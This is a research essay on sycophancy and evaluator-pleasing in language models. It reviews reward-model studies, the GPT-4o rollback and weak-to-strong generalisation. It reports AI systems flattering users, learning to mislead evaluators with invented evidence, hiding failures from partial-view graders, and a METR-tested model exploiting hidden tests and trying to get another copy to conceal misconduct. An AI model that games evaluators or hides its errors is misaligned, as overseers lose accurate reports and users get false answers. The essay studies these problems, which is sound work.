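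They also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. If the prompt contains a mistake, that person is likely to believe it and to enjoy hearing it confirmed. Chatbot Arena's users do rate replies to their own prompts, so its result on invalid moral claims fits this idea. However, its overall gap is smaller than HH-RLHF's, which does not obviously fit, and the datasets differ in many other ways. A proper test would have both the prompt's writer and a stranger rate the same answers.

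### When the answer is about the rater

People seem especially likely to reward agreement when they ask about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often models give this kind of approval and how people respond to it. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on requests for personal advice and on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases.

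The article's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". People affirmed the user's action in 39% of the advice cases, so the models' rate would be 58% if the increase is relative, or 88% if it is in percentage points. The captions to the results clearly indicate percentage points, because they describe each model's bar as a difference from the 39% human baseline and give an average difference of 48%. That puts the models at about 87%, although the article does not say so explicitly.

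The 87% is the share of approvals among replies that explicitly affirmed or disapproved of the user's action. For the typical model, those replies covered only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues left out the other replies because human annotators could not reliably distinguish implicit approval from neutrality. When they counted approval in other ways, most models still approved more often than people did, but two did not when explicit approvals were counted as a share of all replies.

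Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had found them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Across the experiments, participants rated the supportive replies about 9–15% higher in quality. Those replies also made them more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

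Participants did not seem to notice the bias. According to the preprint, 7% of those who talked to the supportive chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who talked to the critical one. Developers who trained on such ratings would have no obvious way to recognise approval of a one-sided answer as an error.

However, the critical chatbot was a harsh comparison. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, and none of the experiments included a neutral reply. People may have been rejecting condemnation more than honest criticism. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so the supportive chatbot may sometimes have been right. The experiments are good evidence that users reward support, but they don't show how users would have responded to a tactful, truthful reply.

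### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When users' ratings influence training, they can make a model more sycophantic. This happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

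The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said such feedback is often useful but can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the tilting formula, the total reward for agreement may have gone from negative to positive without any increase in β.

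The checks before release also relied on approval, so the people evaluating the trained model partly shared the bias that had entered its training. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and released the update.

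OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The update combined several changes, and the company said that users' saved memories could also worsen sycophancy in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found evidence for a similar effect. Placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

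Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with the Claude models near the low end. Companies can evidently train assistants that seldom agree when they shouldn't, at least on this test. GPT-4o is therefore stronger evidence that a poor mixture of rewards can produce sycophancy than that human feedback always does.

### Answers that raters cannot check

Raters who dislike flattery can still reward falsehoods they can't recognise. Sharma and colleagues examined this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote or generated truthful replies, then used a model to produce 4,096 replies that endorsed the misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They therefore compared the truthful replies with unusually persuasive false ones.

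The Claude 2 reward model scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This was partly because the bare correction lacked an explanation. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the truth higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but they became less reliable on harder misconceptions. These raters had not expressed the false beliefs themselves and had no access to the internet, so their errors probably came more from ignorance than from a wish to be flattered.

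In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to exploit this weakness. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but did not get more answers right. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

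Nobody had instructed these models to mislead. On the reading task, they learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed more thorough ones. The time limit made checking harder than necessary, but companies also have to limit how long raters spend on each answer. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing that training can teach models to please evaluators, because it measured correctness and approval separately, and only approval improved.

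Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of evaluators who see only part of a model's work. Let w be everything the model did and o(w) the part that the evaluator sees. The best a careful evaluator can do is to score the work by its expected value, given what is visible:

*score(w) = expected value of the work, given o(w)*

Two pieces of work that look the same to an evaluator get the same score, even if only one succeeded. Suppose an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The evaluator gives 0 to an installation with a visible error and 0.9 to one with a clean log, because 90% of installations with clean logs have worked in the past. On a difficult job, an agent that succeeds half the time earns 0.45 on average if it reports its failures and 0.9 if it hides them.

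The evaluator might eventually notice that only half of the clean logs come from working installations and lower the score for a clean log to 0.5. Hiding errors would still raise the model's score, because a log with a visible error would still get 0. To change the incentive, the evaluator would have to see more of the work or give some credit for reporting a failure.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result about evaluators who see only part of a model's work. If training finds the policy that looks best to such an evaluator, but another policy would do better, then the chosen policy must make its work look better than it is, give up real performance to make its good work more visible, or both. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen, and the problem doesn't arise where the visible part is enough to identify the best policy. But it means that evaluators can be unbiased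 about everything they see and still reward the appearance of success.

### AI judges and self-sustaining habits

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the reward for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write an AI judge's grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, using 20 such sets of instructions and, separately, instructions that favoured the opposite of each quality.

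All 20 qualities produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites, but the effect was small. The average rate was 39.9% for the qualities, 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to nearly 3 after 1,000, as expected if training gradually magnifies a slight bias in the judge. The researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 at random, the effects went in both directions, so developers who write their instructions carefully may be able to avoid this particular problem.

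Xu, Qu and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Traps* (2026) that sycophancy can also sustain itself. They treat a model as an agent with a simplified picture of how its feedback works, perhaps one that confuses agreement with correctness. The agent acts on that picture, then adopts whichever version of it best fits the resulting feedback. If constant agreement produces feedback that seems to confirm the mistaken picture, the agent has no reason to change.

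This is a questionable description of how companies train chatbots. Reinforcement learning can make agreement more likely without the model holding any beliefs about its raters, and the tilting formula doesn't assume such beliefs. But in ordinary training, too, a habit can prevent evidence against it from appearing. If Olmo's method produced eight answers that all endorsed a user's false belief, their scores wouldn't show what score a correction would have received.

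Similarly, the formula predicts that if a model endorses a false belief 99% of the time and raters prefer the correction 62% of the time, training at β = 4 would reduce endorsement only to 93%. The same β was enough to reduce it from 30% to 5%. Raters who mostly prefer the truth may therefore fail to remove a habit of endorsing false beliefs if an earlier stage of training has made honest answers rare.

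## Whether larger models grow out of the habit

Larger models should get better both at working out what is true and at predicting what an evaluator will approve. Whether they grow out of evaluator-pleasing depends on which improvement more strongly influences the answers they learn to give.

### How size could make the habit worse

In the earlier example, an evaluator made 300 predictable errors in 10,000 questions. A model that spotted half of those errors and raised 200 false alarms scored 95.5%, just below the 96% it would have scored by answering honestly. With the same evaluator, a larger model that spotted 250 of the errors and raised only 50 false alarms would score 98%, so it would do better by pleasing the evaluator than by being honest. On this argument, the habit should grow with model size until the model can predict nearly all of the evaluator's regular mistakes.

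Another argument starts from the tendency of neural network training to find simple solutions. Careful reasoning raises a model's scores in mathematics, programming and history, so learning to reason is simpler than learning a separate trick for each subject. Even badly designed training can teach reasoning, because a model has to be fairly clever to exploit a bug in a test. Flaws in reasoning also tend to cause visible errors. If a model miscalculates a date, the program that uses the date may crash, and the model can look for the mistake. These pressures do much less to make a model honest. A program runs just as well if the model that wrote it misleads its evaluator about how thoroughly it tested the code, so only someone who checks the claim can correct the habit.

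This argument explains why ability could improve faster than honesty, but it doesn't show that pleasing the evaluator is the simpler policy. The rule "report what you believe" also applies in every subject. To please the evaluator in every subject, a model would have to learn what the evaluator gets wrong about nutrition, contract law and old poems, and those mistakes may have no simple pattern. The argument is more convincing for evaluators with a few general weaknesses, such as trusting a confident tone, because a model can exploit those in any subject.

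### How size could help

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that pretraining may already have given a strong model a good grasp of the task. If a model can write complicated code, for example, it should also know whether the code does what the user asked. Its supervisor then only has to bring out that knowledge, which may take few labels. If 10,000 labels contain 300 predictable errors, a model trained on only 500 of those labels would see about 15 of the errors, perhaps too few to reveal a pattern.

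The team, at OpenAI, tested this with small models standing in for human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for the student's performance. All were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The main measure was:

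*gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)*

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
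|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting ChatGPT raters' preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

The student models nearly always beat their supervisors, even though they were trained only to match the supervisors' labels. But their results were weakest at predicting human preferences, the task most like the training of a real assistant. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

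Larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they had the same labels and more capacity to copy them. This is the most direct evidence against the premise.

However, the larger students still copied their supervisors. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and a student agrees with it on 75%, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of the questions.

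More training also increased the copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 more on the preference task, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained this way on unlimited data would copy its supervisor perfectly. The good result for larger students comes from experiments with limited fine-tuning data, whereas the view in question is about models and datasets growing together.

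### Errors that are easy to copy

Students may have had trouble copying their supervisors simply because a small language model's mistakes are hard to predict. Burns and colleagues checked this by changing the mistakes. In one experiment, they used simple classifiers and gave the student all the information its supervisor had used, so it could reproduce the supervisor's decisions exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random, keeping the accuracy the same, the student did much better than its labels. In another test, they put all the errors on the longest questions, and students learned to repeat them much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors.

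The team then made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every question, with the stated opinion always matching the label. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. The larger models had the same knowledge as before, but their answers reflected almost none of it. This setup closely resembles user sycophancy, because the prompt contains an opinion and training rewards agreement with it. It exaggerates the incentive, though, since human raters don't always reward agreement.

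Burns and colleagues explained why their main results might be too optimistic. Their students had never practised predicting small language models, whereas assistants learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which they can use to predict their evaluators. Human raters' mistakes may therefore resemble the added opinion, which students copied at once, more than they resemble a small model's errors.

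They had some success in getting students to trust themselves. An extra term in training rewarded a student for sticking to its own more confident answers:

*loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own answer*

The weight on the student's own answer in the training loss, α, reached 0.75 for the largest students. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this weighting raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. So the larger models had much more ability than ordinary training brought out. When the prompt included the supervisor's opinion, however, the same method recovered less than 5% of the gap on average.

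### Later theory on weak supervisors

Theorists have since tried to explain how student models outperform their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common assumptions: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training discourages fitting the labels too closely, or training stops before the student has learned all the teacher's errors. An advantage that depends on stopping early is a weak defence against evaluator-pleasing, because a developer with more data has good reason to keep training.

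Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out exactly which errors a student inherits, for a simplified kind of learner. Their main case gives:

*student's error = error it would make with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent*

In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes.

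Size has opposite effects on the two terms. If a larger student can represent everything a smaller one can, its error with perfect labels will be the same or lower, but it can also fit more of the supervisor's mistakes. The formula doesn't apply directly to ordinary fine-tuning of language models, which is not linear in the way Li and Cai assume. But it does show that greater capacity alone doesn't protect a model from learning those mistakes, and that Burns and colleagues' finding about larger students needs another explanation.

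Li and Cai also prove that a developer without any correct labels may be unable to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. They construct two situations with identical unlabelled data and identical supervisors. Training on one of the supervisors improves predictions in one situation and worsens them in the other. A small number of trustworthy labels can settle which situation applies, which is reassuring for tasks where someone can establish the truth with some effort.

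*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), which examines how fast error falls as data grows, also finds that the type of error matters. A well-chosen student can always improve faster than a poorly tuned teacher if the teacher's errors are mostly scattered, but only in some settings if they are mostly systematic. Predictable errors are systematic, so they belong to the less favourable case.

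### The dispute over base models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in 2022 by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, was the first paper to directly measure sycophancy in models of different sizes. Its prompts described a user's views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked the model to choose between two answers, one of which matched those views. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, larger models more often gave the answer the user preferred.

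Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that Perez and colleagues found large pretrained models already agreed with users before RLHF, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, thought this was strange, because a base model only continues text and nothing in the prompt indicated that the assistant would share the user's opinions. He ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models and found agreement close to the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for davinci-002, and it didn't rise with size. A commenter reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two later OpenAI models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed with users much more.

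One of the original paper's authors suggested that the two analyses had used different measures. Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Switching to the original measure made almost no difference. Using the original prompt wording raised some figures by a few points and lowered others by a similar amount. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's supposed base model had already received some training as an assistant, but Perez had said it had not.

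The disagreement may reflect real differences between companies' pretraining. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of Google's PaLM by Wei and colleagues, which found sycophancy in base models with at least 62 billion parameters. The sycophancy increased with model size, and again with instruction training.

Perez and colleagues suggested that base models agree with users because they learn from internet text, in which people often talk to others who share their views. A larger model would then agree more because it has learned this pattern better. Even if all base models agreed with users as Anthropic's do, this would not be evaluator-pleasing, because nobody has scored a base model's answers. The agreement still matters for later training, since the effect of a reward depends on how often the model already agrees.

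### The same questions at each stage of training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reran the Perez questions on three open models, using versions saved at each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the user's stated views.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
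| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Although the base models are small by current standards, they agreed with users well above chance, as Anthropic's base models had. Preference training added 0 to 7.2 points. Olmo's largest jump, 11.7 points, came in the final reinforcement learning stage. This is odd because automatic checks do much of the scoring at that stage.

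The results of two other tests, one about factual answers and one about personal advice, also counted against the usual explanation. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons overall, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues argue that the choice of example answers for supervised fine-tuning matters more than raters' preferences.

This weakens the link between sycophancy and approval but doesn't break it. Many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so the open models may have copied sycophancy that those models learned from raters. In all three families, the answers favoured in preference training also showed more of an internal pattern associated with sycophancy than the rejected answers. Christiano's original concern was about models that imitate labellers' answers, which supervised fine-tuning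 trains them to do.

The Perez questions are also limited as evidence about honesty because they ask for opinions. A model can agree with a conservative about tax, and then with a liberal, without lying. On the factual test, where models had to defend correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, the final models gave way less often than their base versions, but still did so 43–68% of the time.

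### Confidence is not resistance

A model can give way less often because it is harder to influence or because it was more confident to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate these possibilities by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question, with and without someone's claim that a wrong option is right:

*lead = log probability of the model's own answer − log probability of the suggested answer*

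*push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim*

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a claim produces a push of 2, a model with a lead of 1.5 may switch, while a model with a lead of 3 will not, although the claim influenced them equally. A larger model that knows the subject better could therefore look less sycophantic without giving the user's opinion any less weight.

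Yao and colleagues examined 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Every base model gave some weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's, which can be reasonable. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with later training gave up its answers more often than its base model did, at every level of confidence.

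When the user also named another answer, most of the trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance rather than a response to evidence. The result weakens the argument that larger models will outgrow the habit, because if clearer knowledge protected models from pressure, they should have abandoned firmly held answers less often.

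Yang and colleagues found much higher rates of caving in among base models, 59–78%, so the two papers' results conflict on where the behaviour starts. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and read the answer directly, while Yang and colleagues used open answers, several rounds of increasingly forceful objections and an AI judge. Base models often produce malformed conversations, which makes the multiple-choice result easier to trust. All the models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so neither paper compares small models with large ones.

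### Comparisons across sizes

Recent comparisons don't show sycophancy rising consistently with model size. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt changed models' answers. The largest model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive on average, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely, so size didn't predict sensitivity well.

*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a much stronger relationship among small models that scored images of fantasy characters. Sycophancy fell as size increased, with a correlation of −0.96. But the reported statistics imply a sample of only about six models, and the task is narrow. The correlation was weaker (−0.74) and not statistically significant for a related measure of scores that didn't match the evidence in the image. *SycoPhantasy* also notes that larger models usually get more varied training data, which might explain the improvement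 equally well.

These results show that sycophancy doesn't always grow with model size, but not that models grow out of evaluator-pleasing, because none of the comparisons changed only the size of the model while keeping the evaluator and training data fixed. Burns and colleagues did make such a comparison, and their larger student models copied fewer mistakes, but only when the mistakes were hard to predict. It is therefore plausible that larger models keep the habit for mistakes they can easily anticipate, but doubtful that they keep it for the rest.

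### Sycophancy in current use

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the best recent figures on real conversations. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader looked for signs of sycophancy, such as excessive praise and unwillingness to disagree.

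Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for roughly a third of the sycophantic ones. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

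Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people had pushed back. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To test this, Anthropic gave new models the beginnings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too.

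Much else changed between the models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused the improvement. Size may have played a part, but Anthropic didn't rely on size alone, since it wrote training data for this problem.

The fall in flattery is also compatible with either policy. Claude graded the training replies and a Claude model graded the conversations in the study, so a mistake they share could go unnoticed in both. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of the grades by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

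### Seeking the score

A model can stop flattering users and still cheat for high scores, for instance by exploiting the hidden tests that score its code.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

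| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as a reliable measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. But it detected cheating by the model at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

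GPT-5.6 Sol could work out what the evaluator would accept, and it used that ability to get the score without doing the task as intended. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models simply grow out of the habit. However, METR did not examine the rewards the model had received in training, so its tests can't establish that training taught the model to cheat. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. And OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so although GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and more capable than the earlier models it was compared with, it may not be larger.

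Cheating may also be harder to train away than flattery. Anyone can spot a fawning reply, and developers can write training examples that penalise it. A successful exploit of a hidden test looks like a correct solution, so training rewards it until somebody investigates. If developers penalise only the exploits they find, training can push a more capable model towards exploits they are less likely to find.

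METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR says it might become more worried if future models show far fewer problems, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

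## Whether more varied training data removes the habit

Varying the coin's position worked in CoinRun because the scores stayed correct, but developers can't count on correct scores when they vary a chatbot's questions. Variety helps only if honest and evaluator-pleasing models would answer some of the new examples differently, and if the honest answer earns the higher score on those examples.

### What each example teaches

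Suppose training teaches a model to copy the approved answers in a dataset, and the result is either an honest model or an evaluator-pleasing one. Each example then changes the odds between them according to Bayes' rule:

*new odds of honesty = old odds × P(approved answer, if honest) / P(approved answer, if pleasing)*

As in the earlier calculation about simplicity, we assume that each model gives the answer its policy favours with a probability of 31 in 32, and otherwise gives the other answer.

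| Example | Honest model gives the approved answer | Pleasing model gives it | Odds of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator is right | Nearly always | Nearly always | Unchanged |
| Random error | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 | Unchanged |
| Predictable error | 1 in 32 | Nearly always | Divided by 32 |
| Separating case with a true label | Nearly always | 1 in 32 | Multiplied by 32 |

Only true labels on separating cases favour honesty, and the usual evaluator can't supply them, because it gets those questions wrong.

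More data from the same evaluator therefore adds predictable errors that count against honesty, while the random errors favour neither policy and average out. Adding new subjects doesn't help, because at best the evaluator makes no predictable errors about them and the odds between the two policies stay the same.

By the same arithmetic, correcting one predictable error replaces a division by 32 with a multiplication by 32. The dataset in the earlier example therefore favours honesty once developers have corrected just over half of its 300 predictable errors, or about 1.5% of the 10,000 questions. But the calculation compares only two policies, and other policies can fit the corrected data.

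### Labels from a better evaluator

A model can learn to please whoever corrects the evaluators' mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose the people who judge the SmartVault's footage miss some fake diamonds, so the developers bring in experts with more time and better sensors. The experts' labels penalise a reporter that simulates the original judges, but not one that simulates the experts. A reporter that simulates the experts matches the honest reporter wherever the experts are right and scores higher wherever they are predictably wrong. The same thing can happen again if the developers hire an even better team.

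Better labels are still worth collecting, even though the regress is a good reason not to expect them to eliminate the problem. If each new evaluator makes half as many predictable errors as the last, a pleasing model's error rate on the harder questions in the earlier example falls from 40% to 20%, and then to 10%.

The habit would end if evaluators could catch every falsehood that the model could identify, because there would be no cases left where the true answer differs from the one evaluators accept. It might end sooner because better evaluators are harder to simulate. Predicting the verdict of a team that studies footage for a week may take far more work than predicting what someone will conclude from a glance at it. At some point, it could become easier for the model to look up what it already knows than to predict the verdict. Nobody knows where that point is, and a model might find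 shortcuts, such as learning which sorts of fake the team usually catches.

Developers can also make the evaluator harder to anticipate. Suppose five evaluators are each predictably wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, their mistakes are unrelated, and one of them, chosen at random, scores each answer. A model that doesn't know who will score it does best by giving the answer that most of the five would approve. That answer is false only when at least three of them make the same mistake, which happens on about 0.9% of questions. However, having five evaluators doesn't help with a misconception they all learned from the same textbook. AI graders trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes.

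Random audits work in a similar way. Suppose an auditor who gets separating cases right rechecks 2% of answers. On a separating case, a falsehood earns a point 98% of the time and the truth earns one 2% of the time, so honesty earns more on average only if an audited answer counts more than 49 times as much as an ordinary one. The method also fails if the model can tell which answers the auditor will check, or if the auditor can't establish the truth.

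### Christiano's translation experiment

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) proposes a way to study these questions with existing models. Its example is a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text, without a large collection of translations. The evaluators speak only English and want to ask the model about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and about word meanings in a dictionary, but they can't check whether a speaker sounds angry or sad.

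The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The developers train it to answer questions about grammar and meaning accurately, then ask it about tone. The evaluators can't judge those answers, but the experimenters can bring in bilingual speakers who can. The model may answer worse about tone because tone is harder than grammar, so Christiano suggested comparing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one not. Researchers could also divide the questions differently, for example by training on sentences at up to an eighth-grade reading level and testing at college level.

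Christiano guessed that training on two categories alone would not work. But evaluators who don't know French still know what an answer about tone should look like. If they ask whether the author is angry or sad, and the model answers that "en colère" means "angry", they can mark it down for not answering the question. They can also compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning, or ask about the same expression in several sentences and penalise contradictions. These checks would leave only models that tell the truth and models that "have learned how to bullshit effectively". Since the model must be accurate about grammar and meaning anyway, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest policy to learn.

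Machine learning usually generalises better from a thousand varied categories than from a few, but Christiano was most interested in three to five because he thought the real problem looked like that. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On harder questions, careful people make mistakes that only a very thorough analysis can catch, and on the hardest they never get the right answer. Developers can collect any number of examples at each of the first three levels, but that gives them only two jumps in difficulty from which to predict the third. Questions from a thousand subjects would all belong to the first level if people could check the answers quickly.

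He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%, and worried that even a positive result might be misleading. Pretraining may favour honesty here, because the training text contains passages that resemble honest answers about French but not convincing nonsense about it. A better test might use a model that plays a game such as Go or StarCraft and must explain what is happening in it.

Christiano did not expect GPT-3 to follow the evaluator-pleasing policy, because he thought it would fail for more mundane reasons first. But if existing models generalised well, he would lean towards seeing evaluator-pleasing as the main reason for pessimism about generalisation. This is close to the view that evaluator-pleasing will make up a large share of the remaining failures, although it depended on a result nobody had yet obtained.

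A sceptical commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The commenter argued that plausibility checks can't distinguish a completely honest model from a coherent one that is often wrong, because both would pass. Rewarding plausible answers had already produced plausible falsehoods elsewhere, so the commenter gave such checks less than a 1% chance of working on their own. Christiano replied that nobody had tried very strict checks. He argued that a model has to understand what words mean to people to stay coherent under any amount of questioning, and that telling the truth may then be easiest.

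Another commenter imagined a model that gave coherent but wrong answers 17% of the time after training for coherence, compared with 10% after training on correct answers. Christiano said he would tentatively count even this as a negative result. He and the sceptic agreed that failure would weaken the case for relying on generalisation, but not the case for helping people check harder questions.

### From easy questions to hard ones

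Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested one of these jumps. They gave models only easy examples and then asked hard questions, using measures of difficulty such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The questions covered school and college science, mathematical word problems and general knowledge. Most of the main results come from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Their measure was:

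*gap recovered = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with no examples)*

If a model scores 50% on hard questions with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap. In practice, they usually recovered between 70% and 100% across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The share recovered may begin to fall when the test questions are much harder than the examples. Burns and colleagues measured their gap from a weak supervisor's accuracy, so their percentages aren't comparable with these.

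Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. Easy examples can even work better than hard ones when hard ones cost more or contain more labelling errors. Developers may therefore be able to leave out many of the questions their evaluators get wrong, so that models no longer score higher by pleasing the evaluator than by answering correctly.

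However, the experiment can't show that the models were honest. A model that predicted what a well-educated person would say could have done just as well as one that reported its own beliefs. The easy labels were mostly right, so training on them favoured neither approach, and experts know the answers to the hard questions.

### Tests for particular habits

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, showed that good average results can hide bad habits. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction, then tested them on 69 combinations of training and test data. In some combinations, the test data was very different from the training data. After training on programming questions, LLaMA-30B, another Meta model, chose the right answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

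The team designed other tests to expose a particular habit. The table gives some of LLaMA-30B's results. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows roughly what the model could score, based on training it on up to 650 examples from the test subject.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Achievable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Following requests for unhelpful answers | 12% | 100% |
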